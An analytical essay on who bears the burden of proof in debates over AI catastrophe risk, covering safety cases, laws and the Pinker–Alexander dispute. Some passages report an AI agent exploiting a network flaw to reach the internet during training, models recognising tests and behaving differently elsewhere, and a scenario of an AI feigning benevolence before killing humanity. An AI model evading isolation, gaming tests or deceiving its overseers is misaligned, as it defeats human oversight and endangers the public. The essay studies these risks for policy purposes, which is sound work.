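In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government's use of power is legitimate only if the government can justify it. They say a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". A law closing every shop on Sundays because God commands rest would fail this test, since people of other faiths can reasonably reject that reason, while a law requiring smoke alarms would pass because anyone can check the fire statistics. In their view, a forecaster's p(doom) lacks an explanation that a government could give the public.

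The philosopher John Rawls similarly argued that citizens should rely on scientific conclusions only when these are uncontroversial, but he was mainly concerned with constitutional questions and basic justice. Ordinary safety rules often rest on disputed science. In 1976, for example, a US appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict lead in petrol, although manufacturers of lead additives still contested the evidence of harm.

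The test is whether people could still reject a claim after a fair look at the evidence. A claim doesn't fail just because somebody powerful denies it. For example, WLRN reports that President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", but his denial alone doesn't make the claim fail the test.

A more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor ask only the government for a justification, when building a system can also impose risks on people who had no say in the decision. A company that trains agents that might escape is acting on its own controversial belief that its safeguards will work. People whose hospitals and banks depend on the internet can reasonably reject that belief.

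Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that everyone imposes some risk on strangers. A person who drives to work endangers pedestrians without asking them, and life would stop if every risk like this needed permission. States usually allow small risks and restrict large ones, but people disagree about how large the risk from AI is. So the lack of consent doesn't by itself put the burden on developers, but it does show that a government that leaves them alone isn't making a neutral choice and is also relying on a belief that reasonable people can reject.

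Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher who wanted the state to do very little, thought it could prohibit some activities that merely risked harming others, provided that the people disadvantaged by the prohibition received compensation. Compensation partly answers the worry about policies that burden some people more than others. A government that restricted open models could compensate the businesses that depend on them, although it would still have to explain to taxpayers why the restriction was worth paying for.

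The legitimacy argument counts more against a policy the more that policy relies on predictions. A rule that companies must train their most capable agents without live internet access can be justified by the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody disputes, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence relies on claims about machines that don't yet exist. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears, it may be too late. A government can start with rules that produce evidence, such as audits and compulsory incident reports, since these cost developers relatively little and help the public judge any harsher proposal.

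### How a safety case works

A developer can use a safety case to meet its burden of proof without proving that a system is safe in all circumstances. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear industries already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the argument "defensible" as well as structured, so critics need to be able to see what they would have to challenge.

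A company might claim that no agent in a training run will damage a computer outside the company. It could argue that the training computers have no internet connection, and that if an agent finds a way round this, monitors will stop it before it does any damage. To support the first point, the company could report the results of attempts to break out. To support the second, it could show how quickly it notices an escape and shuts the run down. OpenAI says it can stop its models' output within 35 seconds of a command. A critic can ask whether the claim covers enough, whether the two points establish it, and whether the evidence supports each point. For instance, a 35-second shutdown helps only if someone notices the escape in time to give the command.

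The main arguments for safety become harder to support as systems improve:

| Argument | Typical evidence | Problem with a very capable system |
|---|---|---|
| It couldn't cause a catastrophe | It fails tests of dangerous skills | It may start to pass them |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers try to get past them and fail | It may find a gap the testers missed |
| It wouldn't try | It behaves well in tests | It may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere |

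On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief of global affairs listed stronger isolation of research systems among the company's improvements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Eleven days later, an agent that OpenAI was training exploited a flaw in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also found that models become more difficult to monitor as their capabilities grow, which makes good behaviour harder to confirm.

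### OpenAI's plan for training

A week after that escape, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

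*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Once training is under way, it pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.

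These rules make stopping the default inside the company, because a single veto or an unanswered alarm halts the run. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they may well overlook the same flaw. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto. That would widen the range of opinions, but an outside regulator would be even more independent.

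He also writes that "no one knows how" to make such a case, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to one for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the guidelines tend to list risks, because a list leaves out whatever nobody thought of. The physicists who left lithium-7 out of their model of Castle Bravo could have filled in a long checklist without discovering their mistake.

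A developer that can't support a safety case can sometimes make a narrower claim. For example, it might not be able to show that agents are safe on the open internet, but could show that they are safe on isolated computers. This works less well for a superintelligence, which might get past any isolation that people could devise. The developer would then have to stop if it carried the burden of proof, but could otherwise go ahead without showing that the system was safe.

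The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use the finished model. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't say that it must.

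### Where the burden lay at the end of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes it as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The audits apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and auditors check whether the company follows it. Because the company writes the framework itself, its legal burden is mainly to show that it keeps its own commitments, a weaker requirement than showing that its models are safe.

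TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). The maximum penalty is $3 million, which is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that needs an audit. None of these duties had taken effect at the start of December 2026. A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begins in January 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

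The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the company must assess and reduce that risk unless it successfully argues for an exception. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models, fine their makers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has a burden too, because it can demand new safeguards only if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both European and Californian duties, covers the company's released models, but covers internal ones only where they might circumvent oversight.

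Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it creates no legal burden. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but argued that a single company backing away from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

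In February, Anthropic had loosened its own commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's progress is not evidence that Anthropic's models are safe. It may suggest that a pause by Anthropic alone would remove little of the risk, which lowers r in the threshold formula, but Anthropic then has to show this.

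Amodei's more recent position still leaves Anthropic to decide for itself whether to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Critics would therefore have to persuade the company that safety was impossible, whereas its old promise required it to have safeguards before it went ahead. Anthropic has shown more caution than this implies. InfoCom reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research on later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

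Lawmakers and companies have proposed several rules for when the US government could stop a system. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Frontier Act in July with five cosponsors. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers Anthropic's draft bill, and Amodei outlined a different approach on 30 November.

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | What would justify stopping it |
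|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Amodei's outline | The government | Capabilities above a set limit without matching safeguards |

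The Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft require the government to show that disaster is near. This protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government would struggle to show this for a danger that stays hidden until late. Under Amodei's outline, the government would only have to show that a company's safeguards had fallen behind its model's capabilities. The outline also leaves states free to pass stricter laws, whereas Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on outside evaluation.

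OpenAI has also accepted a burden of proof in principle. Lehane wrote that developers should have to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place", and in its latest proposal OpenAI says they should do so whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI favours measuring capability with a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests, but outsiders can't verify the scores the company has published. Without an independent check, a developer could decide for itself when it owed evidence and whether it had given enough.

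## What each side owes the other

Governments can place a burden of proof on AI developers by law, but nobody has the authority to place one on two people arguing in public, so they have to work out for themselves what each can fairly ask of the other. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander faced this problem in the autumn of 2026.

In September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined on 26 September in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*, but gave four arguments against expecting an AI catastrophe. Alexander answered on 6 October. Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

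### What Pinker and Alexander asked each other to show

In his September letter, Pinker called the risk that AI will destroy humanity exaggerated, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He said that stories about a "paperclip maximiser", which sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate and assume that an AI would pursue a single goal fanatically. He was in effect asking those who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe to explain why a very intelligent machine would seek power at all.

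He also repeated his complaint that they treat intelligence as a single quantity. In a passage Alexander quotes, he argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will pass human intelligence at some point. He cited studies that found a general factor of intelligence in rats, primates and birds. He suspects that a machine's intelligence depends on its size and training data much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons, but he told Pinker that he didn't need to accept this. That helped them avoid arguing about a theory that Alexander's conclusion doesn't require.

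Pinker is right that a machine would need experiments. It could not discover how a new virus behaves just by thinking about it. But human scientists need experiments too, so this limits how quickly a machine could overtake them but doesn't show that it couldn't.

Alexander wanted Pinker to give a good reason for expecting progress to stop at any particular point, and used Pinker's earlier doubts to show how such expectations had failed. He dates the first of these doubts to 2019, the time of GPT-2. Alexander says Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep making GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

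In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Steven Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Both sides could later test their expectations against its successor, GPT-4, which could do sums.

Pinker conceded in September that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. His record is a reason to discount his forecasts of capability. The 2023 remark is hard to judge right or wrong, though, because METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, while Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady number of points a year. His record has little bearing on his main objection, because none of these forecasts was about whether a capable machine would seek power.

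### Pinker's use of "AI 2027"

Pinker opened his November essay with a passage from "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits for a chance to attack. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and Pinker used those two words as the heading above the passage.

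Incredulity about the spray is only evidence that someone's prior is low. The chance that an AI kills people with this particular spray is tiny, but Alexander's estimate of about 20% covers every way AI could cause extinction. Finding the spray absurd is therefore a weak reason to lower that estimate. Nor should anyone raise it because the story is vivid.

Pinker noted that Alexander hasn't said when extinction would come, but that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the scenario's most likely year when it was published, with median dates somewhat later. In the scenario, people die in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of an earlier stage, when AI becomes powerful enough to make the rest possible, and not the year Alexander expected everyone to die. The most likely year can also be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year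 but still has an 85% chance of being wrong.

People who forecast when powerful AI will arrive should be held accountable for their dates. Suppose they gave it a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.95, so the odds that their view of progress is better than the sceptic's should fall by a little over a third. That would be a real setback for their timing forecast, but it wouldn't show that powerful AI is safe.

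Pinker reports Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction as a range, from one in five to one in three, but these are two separate estimates. The higher comes from a 2023 post and the lower from *My AI Opinions*, posted in June 2026. Alexander's odds of catastrophe halved over those three years, while AI became far more capable.

### What claimants owe

Both men could have avoided some of these misunderstandings by following a few rules. A claimant should:

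- Say how strong the claim is. Evidence that a catastrophe is possible doesn't show that it is likely, and a critic needs to know which of these to dispute.
- Fix the terms. If "intelligence" changes its meaning halfway through an argument, a critic can refute one meaning and find that the claimant has moved to the other.
- Give premises that people can deny one at a time. A critic who can only accept or reject a whole story can't show where it goes wrong.
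- Compare catastrophe with rival outcomes, such as a failure that people manage to reverse. Evidence supports catastrophe only if it is more probable on that outcome than on the others.
- Name findings that would lower the estimate. If nothing could lower it, it doesn't depend on evidence.

Alexander does well on the first two. He puts the chance of doom at 20%, which is the serious-risk claim, so Pinker can't fairly ask him to show that doom is likely. He also explains what he means by intelligence, pointing to abilities that tend to improve together.

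Alexander's argument about successive GPT models isn't enough to support his 20% estimate, because it covers only capability and timing. A critic could agree that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than any human and still deny that it would seek power or that it would succeed, so Alexander has to defend those steps separately. His reasoning does suggest that he should lower his estimate if several larger and more expensive models in a row do no better than the ones before.

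Stating premises separately also lets people from other fields check them. Talking Points Memo endorses a complaint by Gary Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. "AI 2027" relies on a disease that spreads silently to almost everyone and then kills on command. A virologist who doesn't know how neural networks learn could still judge whether anyone could make such a disease. If she said no, the authors would have to find another way for the AI to kill everyone or lower their estimate.

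### What critics owe

A critic has fewer duties, because she can reject an argument without offering a rival forecast. But once she says publicly that the danger is small or imaginary, she should:

- Name the premise she rejects, so that nobody wastes time on the premises both sides accept.
- Answer the best-known reply to her objection. Otherwise claimants can only repeat it.
- Give her own probability, or at least say which precautions she would support. "Unlikely" can mean 5% or one in a billion, and these justify very different policies.
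- Name findings that would raise her estimate. Someone who asks for evidence should be able to say what it would look like.

Pinker names the premise he rejects. In a passage reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he wrote that doomsday stories project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who warn of catastrophe use in their argument, so both sides agree that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine the goal of dominating anyone.

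When skeptics ask why a machine would *want* to rule us, claimants reply with the instrumental convergence thesis. They think a machine would take power as a means to some other goal, so repeating the question doesn't answer them.

Pinker gave a better answer in 2022, when he objected to the idea of a single-minded paperclip maximiser in a contribution to Aaronson's blog. He pointed out that natural selection gave humans many goals, such as comfort, reputation and the well-being of people they love, which they can trade off against one another. A machine that also cared about obeying people might give up resources to obey. Claimants can then ask how developers would make it care enough, which is a more specific question than whether intelligence leads to domination.

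It's harder to tell what follows from Pinker's view that the risk is exaggerated, since that could mean any figure below Alexander's. In our running example, a critic at 5% would support the research and oppose the ban, while a critic at 0.01% would oppose both. Pinker does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints seriously. To address them, according to IT之家, he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Their practical disagreement may therefore be mainly about whether to slow AI down.

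Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's earlier remedy for an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "don't build one". This is good advice, but it is reassuring only if we expect companies to follow it. In September, Pinker admitted that he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. Anyone who relied on their restraint should now put the risk somewhat higher.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, meets these standards less well. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI, but ranked it with aliens landing tomorrow because the probability "appears to be fairly low". Most people would put the chance of aliens landing tomorrow far below one in a billion, while "fairly low" could describe a 5% risk. Kaplan also said that people believe in the danger mainly because of science fiction. That may explain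 how the idea spread, but it doesn't identify a false premise in the argument.

Some critics, like Talking Points Memo, share Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such numbers, and the rule allows for that objection. A critic who says "I'd fund research and require audits, but I wouldn't halt development" has made her threshold for action clear enough without inventing a percentage.

### Finding the premise that divides two people

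People often leave out the premise they disagree about because they think it's obvious. Koçak and colleagues built their method to find such premises. Two language models independently break a speaker's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compares their work and writes the final version. The models label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. They also mark whether the speaker stated the premise or left it unstated even though the argument doesn't make sense without it. In the podcast interviews, about three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, but only 5% of their forecasts.

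Marc Andreessen said in an interview that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added the premise, which he left unstated, that it is extraordinary to claim AI will destroy humanity. Someone who makes that claim could accept his maxim but reject the premise.

To compare two speakers, the models identify premises that can't both be true, then identify which of these conflicts would disappear if the speakers settled another one. They found seven conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy, but only three that didn't depend on any other. Those three are about the pace of progress, the value of past countermeasures, and whether well-behaved AI systems could stop the ones that go wrong.

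LeCun also compares AI to a jet engine, which engineers made safer over decades, while Yampolskiy prefers his comparison to a perpetual motion machine. According to the models, they would resolve that conflict if they agreed on how gradually AI will improve, so they could discuss that instead of the analogies.

Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check part of the method. The students extracted the arguments from summaries of thirty speakers' views, then judged the models' versions. In the first check, on output from November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. In the second, on output from June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. These are good results, but language models had written the summaries, and the students could not catch mistakes in them. The second check also reused the same summaries. Neither check tested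 how well the models identify conflicts between speakers or decide which conflicts depend on others.

The method's categories don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the burden of proof because it would be hard to classify two people who agree on every forecast but disagree about who has to prove what.

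### A critic's claim that needs evidence

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. In their reconstruction, its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
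- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts people from present harm.

Someone who argues that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms has to show that each alleged effect exists, that such talk caused it, and that it takes attention away from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction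 is possible but judge the argument "largely unsupported".

One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and that is a reason to check their examples. The examples about legislation are out of date. Illinois has since passed its law on catastrophic risks, so it's easier to show that politicians write laws about future dangers. A critic would still have to show that this set back laws about present harm.

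Whether concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms depends partly on what we count. Suppose spending on present harms rises from $10 million to $12 million while spending on extinction risk rises from $1 million to $20 million. The share that goes to present harms falls from 91% to 38%, but the people working on them have more money than before. To show that they lost out to a distraction, a critic needs some reason to think they would otherwise have received more than $12 million.

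In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus says that people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this hype may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, pressed Anthropic so hard over military uses of its AI. Governments have wanted powerful new weapons without any prompting from people who feared them, so Marcus needs evidence that the warnings made officials more interested than they would otherwise have been, such as memos that cite the warnings.

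The Distraction Argument is about what we should discuss. Even if warnings do distract people, this doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so a critic who uses the argument still owes a separate reason for thinking that the risk is low.

### The claim that delay costs lives

Supporters of rapid AI development also make high-stakes claims. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He is predicting a catastrophe caused by caution, so he has the same duties as someone who predicts one caused by AI.

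"Any deceleration" *will* cost lives is the strongest form of the claim, and "deceleration" could refer to many policies. Halting the training of the largest models is different from halting the use of AI to design medicines. Set out as separate premises, the argument might be:

1. Advanced AI would prevent many deaths.
2. The proposed pause would delay those benefits.
3. The delay would cost more lives than the pause would save.

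About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. If a one-year pause delayed every benefit by a year, 6 million more people would die. But if AI has only a 50% chance of bringing such benefits, and the pause would delay them by only three months because researchers could keep using existing systems, the expected number of additional deaths falls to 750,000.

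We also have to compare this with the deaths that the pause might prevent. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that the pause would remove a tenth of the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe without the pause | Expected lives saved by the pause |
|---|---|
| 0.12% (the sceptical forecasters' median) | 960,000 |
| 1% | 8 million |
| 20% (Alexander's estimate) | 160 million |

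By the sceptics' estimate of the risk, the pause is worthwhile if it leads to 750,000 deaths but a mistake if it leads to 6 million. By Alexander's estimate, it is worthwhile in both cases, provided that it removes a tenth of the risk.

People who say that delay causes deaths should also name findings that would change their minds. Their estimate of those deaths should fall if medicines designed by AI turn out to fail in trials as often as other medicines, and rise if new models quickly produce treatments that older ones couldn't. Supporters of a pause, the critics in this dispute, shouldn't dismiss the lost cures as speculation while relying on estimates of extinction that are no better tested. They should either say which of the three premises they reject, or accept that a pause would cause deaths and argue that it is still justified.

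### When declining to engage is reasonable

Pinker had a good reason to refuse a live debate, which he thought was a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander agreed, and said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable. A debater on a stage can't stop to check a surprising claim, and an audience may mistake a slow answer for a weak one. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira titled one segment of an October discussion "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" Pinker doesn't, but he has argued about AI before a large audience for years, so he owes that audience a reply to serious objections, which he can give in writing.

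Nobody has to answer attacks on their character before discussing an argument. In 2023, in remarks that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Pinker said that people who fear AI share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements, but membership of a movement isn't a premise in anyone's argument. Alexander had once given better advice about Pinker himself, in a passage that Stafforini quotes in *Steven Pinker*. He described Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for people to evaluate, and said it was pointless to ask whether Pinker deserved respect.

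Someone can reasonably stop arguing when an opponent won't say what he is claiming, or repeats an objection without responding to the answer. A person who has never taken a public position can decline to argue simply because she is busy. In either case, the person who refuses can keep her own estimate of the risk, but refusing to argue doesn't refute the other side, and she shouldn't later say that it had no answer.

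Other critics want to discuss AI but reject the terms of the debate. Prospect argues that the real reply to warnings of extinction is to challenge "the framing" rather than the numbers, because the AI industry has set those terms and interviewers treat its insiders with awe. A critic who takes this view can decline to debate probabilities on television and ask the programme to invite a virologist or a power engineer too. But if she also tells viewers that AI won't kill them, she has made a forecast, and they can fairly ask what it's based on.
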